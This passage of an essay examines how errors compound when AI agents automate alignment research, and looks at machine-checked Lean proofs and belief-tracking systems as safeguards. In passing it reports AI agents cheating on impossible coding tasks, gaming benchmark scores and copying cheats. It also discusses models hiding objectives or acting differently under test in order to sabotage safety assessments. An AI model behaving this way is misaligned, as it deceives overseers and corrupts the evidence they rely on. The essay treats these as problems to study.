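A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts this risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

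The same formula applies to the ten studies. Their favourable results raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to a third, because an unsafe system would almost certainly have failed if the assumption were true. If the assumption is false, the studies provide no evidence about safety, and the chance that the system is unsafe is still one half. The overall chance that it is unsafe is therefore half of a third, or one sixth, which is the missing 17%.

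The 20% figure is invented, and a well-tested assumption would deserve much less doubt. But even a 1% chance that the assumption is false limits confidence to 99% when starting from even odds. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and they treat this as a lower limit on the share of papers with serious flaws.

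A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, estimated the chance that the machine would produce a dangerous form of matter at below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected argument still gave a very low risk, so the gap weakened the support for the original conclusion but didn't show it was false.

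### A misleading assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. The product of that research is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate drawn from all the evidence of how likely the next system is to be safe. In their paper, "safe" means that the system is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument runs as follows:

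1. People judge some of the necessary tasks badly.
2. The agents' research will therefore contain errors that nobody detects.
3. These errors may be harder to spot than human ones, and the agents are more likely to share them.
4. Whoever combines the results may treat them as more independent than they are.
5. An overconfident assessment may lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone can correct the mistake.

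They assign no probability to any of these steps and do not conclude that people should stop automating. Two of the four, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since joined the founding team of *Resolution* (formerly *Sequent*), an organisation that plans to use automation to reach higher confidence in alignment.

The claim about human judgement rests on a measurement problem. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about the real system. If people judge this badly and train agents on their approval, the agents learn to satisfy the same faulty judgement.

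An assessment can be bad because individual studies are wrong, or because someone combines the studies badly even though they are all correct within their stated uncertainty. Checking each study better helps only with the first problem.

### Letting benchmarks decide

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and answer that in their work "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix succeeds. Their results partly support them. For all ten faults they studied, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. If the score measures the fault well, an agent can be wrong about why its method works without doing harm.

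But people still had to decide what counted as a good measure. They used three to five benchmarks for each fault. When agents optimised only one, the improvement did not generalise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a revised version of the study, limits its claim in the title. It also warns that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one.

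In one small example from the study, separate checks all passed even though the evidence as a whole points to a problem. The agents' methods were not supposed to damage general abilities, so an automatic check rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop. All ten winning methods passed, yet the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. The true probability is higher, because all ten runs used the same 200 prompts and some shared a starting model, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as noise. Chen and colleagues report it and say that the check can rule out only a collapse.

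Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to write their own metrics eventually, which would remove the main safeguard in this study. Optimising against a flawed metric can also increase the effect of the flaw. If agents try 150 methods against the scorer that reads only 100 words, and keep the one for which it counts the fewest deceptive answers, they will tend to select a method that makes the chatbot long-winded. If fifty teams each did this, they would all report success.

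### Starting with work that is easy to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 for automating the easier parts of alignment research first. In some of this work, researchers only have to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Most empirical research takes more judgement, but further experiments can test its predictions, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating similar work in physics and biology. Carlsmith worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as threat models and overall strategies, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He would use large amounts of automated empirical work to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

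He also points out that these agents only need to match the best human researchers, so people would not have to evaluate superhuman work at this stage. And companies that want to automate biology or engineering will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

However, Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The company with ten favourable studies went wrong at this step. His plan may produce better tools for combining evidence, but it can't remove the need to do so.

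Pfau doubts that the easy part can be separated from the rest. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people cannot recheck them all. Most of these choices may not affect the conclusion, but one that does can look minor. In the chatbot program, for example, reading only the first 100 words could have looked like a small choice to save time.

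Relying on experiments alone raises a related problem. *Automation collapse*, an earlier post from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which agents invent new alignment methods and people judge those methods only by test results. People would then need an argument for why passing those tests means that a system is safe. The post concludes that this argument deserves as much scrutiny as one for a method written by people. The argument is part of A in the formula above.

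### Are the agents' errors worse than human ones?

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that agents' errors will be hard to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share their mistakes, as models do when they write the same program separately. Some future arguments may also be too hard for people to follow.

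Bowkis and colleagues give these reasons but cite no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in equally difficult work by people and by agents. As one example of current faults, they note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

There is better evidence that agents produce similar work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking used one family of training techniques. The agents took these approaches from the dominant literature. For two other faults, they switched to a different technique once it scored better, so clear feedback can lead agents to abandon a shared approach. In research without a score, they would have less reason to switch.

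The checkers were also alike. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, inspected the code for forbidden shortcuts and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. Another Claude model ran the behavioural audits and judged them. The inspection after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of those 39 reran the same method to get a better score by chance. This shows that a model can catch some cheating by similar models, but not how much cheating it misses.

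Human researchers also share assumptions, and the Italian geometers show that a whole school can lower its standards together. Pfau answers that human science has usually had other groups with different habits to correct such errors, but a field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, may have no such groups.

### Discounting the evidence

People who know that AI-generated research is unreliable may not believe ten favourable studies. They would then stay closer to their original view, and the main harm would be wasted research rather than false confidence. This is a serious objection to the claim that people will combine the results as if they were independent.

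Trusting each study less delays false confidence but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a reader lets each favourable study multiply the odds of safety by 1.2 instead of 3. After ten studies, the reader is 86% confident, close to the correct 83%. After thirty, confidence reaches 99.6%, although the twenty new studies have added no information. To avoid this, the reader has to limit the combined weight of all studies that share an assumption, which requires knowing that they share it.

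Some shared assumptions are easy to identify, as when two studies use the same measuring technique. Bowkis and colleagues point out that others are unknown, and that a group of studies can be connected even when no two of them seem related. They also argue that existing methods for breaking a hard question into easier ones, such as having two AI systems debate it, lack a way to combine correlated answers.

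One proposal is to reduce the number of results that people have to combine. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new outputs that carry the most information. To score these, a second agent would read only the new outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. People could examine a small set much more closely, and might notice an assumption they would have missed among a thousand papers.

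However, the score rewards agreement with the original research, whether or not that research is right. A perfect compression of the chatbot program would still lead the second agent to conclude that method A works better. The proposal therefore makes human checking more practical but does not replace it. If an agent instead picks out the most important existing papers, people have to trust its choice.

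### Each generation supplies the evidence for the next

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people work with copies of an AI system, Agent N, to produce the safety assessment for its successor, Agent N+1. If the assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the research on Agent N+2. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage.

The scheme requires the first agent to have no hidden objectives, but an honest mistake later could let in an agent that has them. That agent would then help produce the evidence about its successor, and could sabotage the program.

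A run of successful assessments is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose five generations in a row each get ten favourable results, and all fifty studies rely on the same assumption as before. If each generation was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a sound method would almost certainly have given at least one of them an unfavourable result. The chance that the assumption is false therefore rises from 20% to 89%, and the chance that all five generations are safe is only 14%. If each generation had a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all five are safe would instead be 88%. Interpreting the record requires an independent estimate of how often the developers produce unsafe systems.

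An early version of this arrangement exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The score came from Petri, an automated audit that tests a model for bad behaviour in invented situations. The agent optimised the Petri score directly, whereas in the main experiments Petri played no part in choosing the methods. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the same score would have been in those experiments.

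### Finding out too late

In most fields, a false conclusion eventually leads to a failure that people can learn from. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) explains why this may not work for alignment. A company can train an AI system to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and learn from its losses, but it cannot release a dangerously misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training. Laboratory substitutes are safer, but they again raise the question of whether they measure the right thing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly notes that people can judge AI capabilities work by revenue and try again after a failure.

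The more optimistic view is that the dangerous step will happen gradually. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic describes the automated researcher as the product of many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adapt their safeguards as they go. A reply to Griffin similarly argues that progress has been fast but continuous and that the gaps between released models have shrunk.

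Small steps help with faults that show up while a system is still too weak to cause a disaster, because developers can then correct both the system and the test that missed the fault. They help less if an assumption fails only above a certain level of ability. A model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot behave differently in the two, so the assumption behind the ten studies could hold for many generations and then fail in the first one that can tell them apart. The developers' long record of accurate assessments would come entirely from the earlier systems.

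## Machine-checked proofs as a foundation

Votes, reviews and repeated experiments all miss some errors, and usually nobody knows how many. Mathematics allows a much stronger check. *Formalization* means writing a statement and its proof in a language in which a computer can check every step. Voevodsky wanted this after finding his own mistakes. A program that does the checking is called a *proof assistant*, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in its shared library, Mathlib. Anyone can use these in a new proof without proving the theorems again.

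### A short proof in Lean

This code defines even numbers and proves two theorems about them:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨i, hi⟩, ⟨j, hj⟩ => ⟨i + j, by omega⟩

theorem even_add_three (a b c : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) (hc : IsEven c) :
    IsEven (a + b + c) :=
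  even_add (a + b) c (even_add a b ha hb) hc
```

By the definition, n is even if n = 2k for some natural number k. The statement of `even_add` is everything between its name and `:=`. It means that, given numbers a and b and evidence that both are even, a + b is even. The proof, which comes after `:=`, takes numbers i and j with a = 2i and b = 2j and uses i + j as the number whose double is a + b. `omega` calls a program that works out the remaining arithmetic.

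Lean converts each proof into a *proof term*, a full record of the argument in Lean's basic logic. A small program, the *kernel*, then checks whether the term proves the statement. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel has only the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in that logic. The software that produces the term can be unreliable, because if a bug in `omega` or a language model introduces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the term. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, consider this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

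### Why depth stops mattering

A theorem in Lean works like a function. Given a, b and evidence that both are even, `even_add` returns evidence that a + b is even. The proof of `even_add_three` passes that evidence back to `even_add`, together with c and evidence that c is even. Lean's kernel checks that each input and result has the required type, so an agent can't apply the theorem to an odd number or rely on a stronger version than the one in the file.

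If each of n ordinary results in a chain has an independent probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n are correct is (1 − e)^n. In a chain of machine-checked theorems, a false one can appear only if the proof checker's kernel or the axioms fail. If the probability of such a failure is κ, the conclusion is true with probability at least 1 − κ, however many theorems it depends on.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of its Claude agents had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. If they had written those 29,500 steps in ordinary prose and made one undetected error per 10,000 steps, the proof would have had a 5% chance of containing no errors.

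Misunderstandings within a chain of proofs also do less harm. If an agent states a lemma that differs from the one it intended, the next proof either fails or uses what the lemma actually states. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to mean what people think they mean.

### Unfinished steps and added assumptions

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and carry on. An author can also declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Both are useful for drafts, but either could leave a hole deep beneath a theorem that looks complete. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends increasingly strict checks:

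| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | Finds gaps and errors in the theorem itself |
| List of axioms | Finds gaps and added axioms anywhere beneath the theorem |
| Replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | Finds theorems that other code slipped past the kernel |
| Comparator, a tool that isolates untrusted code | Confirms that the proof establishes a statement written separately by someone trusted |

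Lean records a list of the axioms each theorem depends on. If a proof is missing in the theorem or in any result it relies on, the list includes `sorryAx`. A finished proof in ordinary mathematics should depend on at most three standard axioms. Anything else on the list is an assumption the author added. An author can also state an assumption as a condition of the theorem, and the list will not show it.

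The same guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, so they call for the strictest check.

### Faults in the kernel

Every theorem in Lean depends on the kernel, much as every other result in the chatbot program depends on the scorer. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The disproof, which he produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry` but relied on a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug three days later to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

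The usual defence is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, although Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove False, all fixed by September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that nanoda also accepted the bogus proof in one of these cases. Different people had made the same mistake, as the students did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

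All three faults needed a deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one. An agent that tries to get its proof accepted by any means is a greater concern, because Vaid's agents readily copied a cheat. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. He still built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem.

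### When the statement is not the claim

A *specification gap* is a difference between the statement a computer checked and the claim people think the check proves. Suppose the definition above left out the 2 and said `n = k`. Every number would then count as even, and both theorems would still pass every check.

A failed proof can reveal a mistake in how a theorem was stated. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is not revealed this way.

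Buzzard also looked at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Fewer than half came with Lean code, and in about 38 of 290 such cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so a later agent that recorded the whole paper as "checked in Lean" would be introducing the error itself.

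Checking a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. If one line in 10,000 contained a mistake that changed the meaning, the statement would have a 57% chance of being right. The proof raises that figure because it rules out mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a real group off the list. It would not rule out an extra entry on the list, which would leave the theorem true but slightly weaker than people thought.

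### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for any human referee to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

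They could do this so quickly because the statement is short:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Human experts had written and examined this statement long before it was proved, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not choose an easier version to prove, and two separate tools confirmed that their theorem matched the existing statement.

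Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda checked all 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the results depend. If one in a million such declarations were wrong on average, the chance that all of them were right would have been 23%. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that older versions of con-leche and a related checker gave no verdict because they did not support one data type in the proof. The current version of con-leche accepted the proof.

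On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Torres describes a project that Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed on November 24, in which volunteers will extract a human-readable proof and study its new mathematics. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that the draft does not prove. These gaps in the explanation cast no doubt on the Lean proof, but they would matter to a research program whose agents took a step from the guide instead of a theorem from the Lean files, because Lean's kernel would not have checked that step.

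### Circuits with and without division

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the power of n that the best possible methods need, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed in a 111-page preprint that the exponent is exactly 9/4. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the preprint came with a partial machine-checked proof.

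Torres identifies a gap between the Lean proof and the paper's theorem. The proof covers *circuits* (fixed sequences of arithmetic operations) that never divide, while the theorem also allows division. The gap affects only the lower limit, because a fast method that never divides is still valid when division is allowed. But a proof that no division-free circuit can do better doesn't by itself rule out a faster circuit that divides.

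A theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1973 fills the gap. It shows how to remove the divisions from a circuit:

1. Shift the inputs so that no divisor is zero at the new starting point.
2. Write each divisor as c(1 − u), where c is a constant and u has no constant term. Then 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + u³ + …
3. Discard every term of degree three or more. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of two inputs, so those terms can't affect the answer.

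Each operation in the old circuit becomes at most a fixed number of operations in the new one, so division can speed up matrix multiplication by at most a constant factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged. The argument works directly for infinite number systems such as the rationals but needs a further step for finite ones.

The mathematical gap therefore closes, but the Lean proof does not include Strassen's step. The full theorem rests on a machine-checked proof and a short human proof that experts have known for half a century. That is strong support, though a record of the result should list both parts.

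### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. For example, an agent could prove that single-threaded programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

The qualifications in that sentence mean that the theorem does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or faults other than memory errors. Such a proof could still be valuable, because many bugs show up on small inputs. But a later agent that shortened the theorem to "this library is secure" would claim much more than the first agent proved.

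Translating code before verifying it can also introduce errors that the proofs don't catch. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used one set of tools to translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and AI systems to prove the translated code correct. Lean's kernel checks those proofs, but it doesn't check whether the translated code behaves like the original.

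### Agents working against a kernel

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a research program built around Lean. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed five long-running Claude agents for 37 days in July and August 2026. The agents produced more than 320,000 lines of formal mathematics, a compiler and a processor design. Hickey reviewed statements and designs but no proofs.

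No incorrect proof entered the record, which is what the kernel is supposed to guarantee. The agents still made many other mistakes. A ledger of errors they caught, mostly in the first two weeks, runs to number 256. It includes claims that went beyond the measurements, outdated citations and badly formed statements. Hickey classified only the first 78 entries, so the share of each kind in the full ledger is unknown. The number of errors that nobody caught is also unknown.

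Lean could not check the project's measurements or its claims of novelty, and several of these were wrong. The project estimated the cost of verification relative to other work, then withdrew the figure the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. The first count of Hickey's working time was seven hours too high because the logs recorded an agent's keystrokes as his. The agents also believed that two results were the first of their kind, until a literature search found predecessors.

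A true statement about the processor can easily suggest that more of it was checked than actually was. In the first version that Hickey submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs that the kernel had checked. Agents had written the code for the other 614 outside Lean. Hickey reports these numbers prominently, but a shorter account might just call the chip verified.

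He also has a partial remedy for specification gaps. For each important theorem, agents write a simpler restatement and prove in Lean that the original implies it. Someone who reads only the simpler version may miss part of what the theorem establishes, but that version can't overstate what the agents proved. A person still has to decide whether it is the claim the program needed. The paper covers one expert's project and was written by that expert with Claude, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how well it would work for others.

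### What a proof cannot reach

A proof assistant establishes what follows from definitions and assumptions, not facts about the world such as the result of an experiment, how a model behaves in real use, or whether a chatbot deceived its users last week. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) give agents rules for checking mathematics and machine-learning experiments, but still regard verification as only partly solved. They say the researcher has to review the work rigorously to reach a high degree of certainty.

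Some parts of an experiment can be checked with proofs. In the chatbot program, agents could try to prove that the scorer counts an answer as deceptive whenever it contains a sentence from a set list of lies, wherever that sentence appears. The proof would fail for lies after the hundredth word, which would expose the fault. But someone has to think of that requirement. An agent that wrote its specification by looking at the finished code might instead prove that the scorer handles the first 100 words correctly. Proofs also could not establish that the list contains the lies that matter.

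Lean can also verify statistical derivations, such as a proof that a test gives false positives at most 5% of the time if its assumptions hold. The brain-imaging software could have come with such a proof and still produced too many false clusters, because its assumption about neighbouring voxels was wrong for real brains.

Formalizing only some of the results still helps. Suppose a conclusion depends on thirty results, each with a 3% chance of error, and agents can formalize ten of them. The chance that all thirty are correct rises from 40% to 54%. If each of the ten formal statements has a 0.5% chance of not meaning what later agents think it means, the chance rises to 52% instead. Almost all of the remaining risk is in the twenty results that need other kinds of checks.

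### The cost

Formalization used to be too slow for ordinary research. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years. The Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a more modern proof, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

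Hickey measured the last five days of his project. The agents generated 28 million tokens and added about 57,000 lines of Lean, while he was engaged for about 37 of the 117 hours. He gives no cost per theorem, because he paid by subscription.

Compiling the Fermat proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores, after Buzzard's own computer had run out of memory. Rechecking a compiled proof can be much faster. Once the Riemann proof had been compiled and exported, con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. A research program can therefore recheck its theorems often, which is rarely practical for its experiments.

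Human attention to statements and definitions is harder to speed up. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage. Such damage could start with a slightly wrong definition in a widely used library. Every theorem that uses the definition would inherit the wrong meaning, and the kernel would still accept them all.

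## Recording what depends on what, and withdrawing it

The proof assistant Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on because each proof names the results it uses. Experiments, code and written conclusions have no such list unless the research program keeps one, and the program needs it when someone finds a false premise. *Withdrawal* means marking a result as no longer accepted, along with any results that lose their support as a consequence. A withdrawal can miss results that inherited the error or discard sound ones.

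### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1970s, for programs that reason by trying out assumptions. Their solution was the *truth maintenance system*, a component that records why the program accepts each belief. In Jon Doyle's 1979 version, each belief has a label, *in* (accepted) or *out* (not accepted), and one or more *justifications*. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises a justification as a list of beliefs that must be in and a list of beliefs that must be out. The second list allows defaults such as "trust the scorer unless there is evidence of a fault". A belief is in if at least one of its justifications holds.

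Take the chatbot program again, and suppose that someone has also counted method B's deceptive answers by hand and got the same number as the scorer. Experiment B then has two justifications, the scorer and the hand count. Experiment A has only the scorer, and the summary that method A works better needs both experiments. When an agent reports the scorer's fault, Doyle's system relabels the beliefs as follows:

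1. "The scorer is faulty" is now in, so the default that supported the scorer fails and the scorer goes out.
2. Experiment A has no other justification, so it goes out.
3. Experiment B loses one justification but keeps the hand count, so it stays in.
4. The summary needs both experiments, so it goes out.

"Out" means unsupported, not false. The justifications stay on file, so if the fault report proves mistaken, experiment A and the summary are marked "in" again without anyone repeating the work.

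The system also has to rule out circular support. If two agents' reports cite each other for the same number, each still seems justified after the original measurement has been withdrawn. Doyle's system accepts a belief only if its reasons lead back to something outside the circle.

### Labels made of assumptions

Johan de Kleer found that Doyle's design made it hard to compare rival views, because the system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. His version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that are each enough to derive it. Let S be the assumption that the scorer is accurate, and H the assumption that the hand count is accurate.

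| Result | Doyle's label, before and after | De Kleer's label before | De Kleer's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | in, out | {S} | none |
| Hand count | in, in | {H} | {H} |
| Experiment A | in, out | {S} | none |
| Experiment B | in, in | {S} or {H} | {H} |
| Summary | in, out | {S} | none |

To label the summary, the system combines each set for experiment A with each set for experiment B, which gives {S} and {S, H}. It then drops {S, H}, because S alone is enough. Once the fault is found, the system records {S} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and deletes from every label any set that contains S.

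The advantage shows when two results conflict and nobody knows which is wrong. Suppose the same person counts method A's answers by hand and gets 180, where the scorer gave 50. S and H can't both be true, so {S, H} becomes a nogood, but each may still be true without the other. "Method A works better" keeps the label {S}, and "method B works better" gets the label {H}. Agents can work on both possibilities until someone examines the scorer. Doyle's system would have to reject one assumption and continue without it. Similarly, when experiments disagreed with Chang's protein structures, other scientists blamed the experiments.

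A step can be wrong even when its premises are right, as when an agent swaps two columns in a summary. De Kleer attaches an extra assumption to the step, in effect "this inference is sound". The system can then withdraw the step by withdrawing that assumption, as it would any other. He advises against deleting a justification directly, because the system may then have to restore old nogoods and recompute every label.

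The drawback of this approach is that n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, about a million for 20 assumptions and a billion for 30. De Kleer considered his system practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only the smallest sets and most contradictions involve just a few assumptions. But *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving*, a technical report from the University of Pennsylvania, notes that labels provably grow exponentially for some problems, and proposes a method that explores only the most promising sets.

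If a conclusion needs thirty results and agents have established each in two separate ways, its full label contains 2³⁰ sets, one for each combination of those ways. A research program that independently repeats all its work would produce this pattern. Doyle's system needs only one label per result, so a program might use his method throughout and keep assumption sets only for the few premises in dispute.

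### Should a belief depend on remembering its reasons?

Philosophers disagree about whether people should revise their beliefs by tracking the reasons for them. The main formal alternative is AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set that includes all their logical consequences, but doesn't record which beliefs are reasons for others. Its rules for adding and removing beliefs change the set as little as possible.

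Suppose an agent believes that method A works better only because it believes that the scorer is accurate, and then has to give up the belief about the scorer. That belief trivially implied "if method A works better, the scorer is accurate", so the agent believed this conditional too. The conditional and "method A works better" together imply that the scorer is accurate, so the agent must also give up one of them. In AGM theory, the choice depends on a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief. The agent may therefore keep believing that method A works better after losing its only reason to, which Doyle's system never allows.

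In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman gave a psychological argument for letting people keep beliefs whose reasons they have forgotten. People soon forget why they believe most of what they believe, so if they had to give up all those beliefs, they would have very few left. Harman held that they should still drop a belief when they think their reasons for it were bad.

Psychologists had already demonstrated a drawback of that rule. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people invented scores on a test of telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them the scores were invented. People given high scores still rated their ability higher than people given low scores did.

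Harman's argument depends on limits that a research program may not have. In the memory system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, each recorded link takes about 80 bytes. Writing the links adds 21% to the text that the memory-writing model processes, which is a modest amount of extra work compared with repeating an experiment. A program that can store its reasons should therefore keep them.

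AGM theory is still right that giving up a belief means losing something of value. Enriques's theorem was true while its proof was faulty, and an agent that strictly tracked reasons would have stopped using it. When a result loses its support, it is usually sensible to recheck it, and a ranking like AGM's could help decide what to recheck first. Agents will also inherit old results with no recorded reasons, and Harman's problem does apply to those. Marking them "unverified" avoids having to choose between trusting and discarding them.

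### Retracted papers and stated assumptions

In most sciences the only public record of dependencies is the list of citations, which does not separate the results a paper relies on from those it mentions in passing. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a 2005 trial of a nutritional supplement, which the journal Chest retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of the 112 post-retraction citations whose context they could read, 107 did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those 107 described the trial in some detail. An earlier study had already shown that people kept citing this paper, so the figures may not be typical of retracted work.

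Theoretical computer scientists were much better prepared when two of their premises failed in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method has an exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis was that no method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network has an exponent below 3. Nobody had proved either hypothesis, so people stated their theorems conditionally, in the form "if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, this other problem also needs about n² steps."

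Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, starting from a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995. All the conditional theorems remain true, since each says only what would follow from a hypothesis. The limits they had supported are another matter, and the stated conditions show what happened to each:

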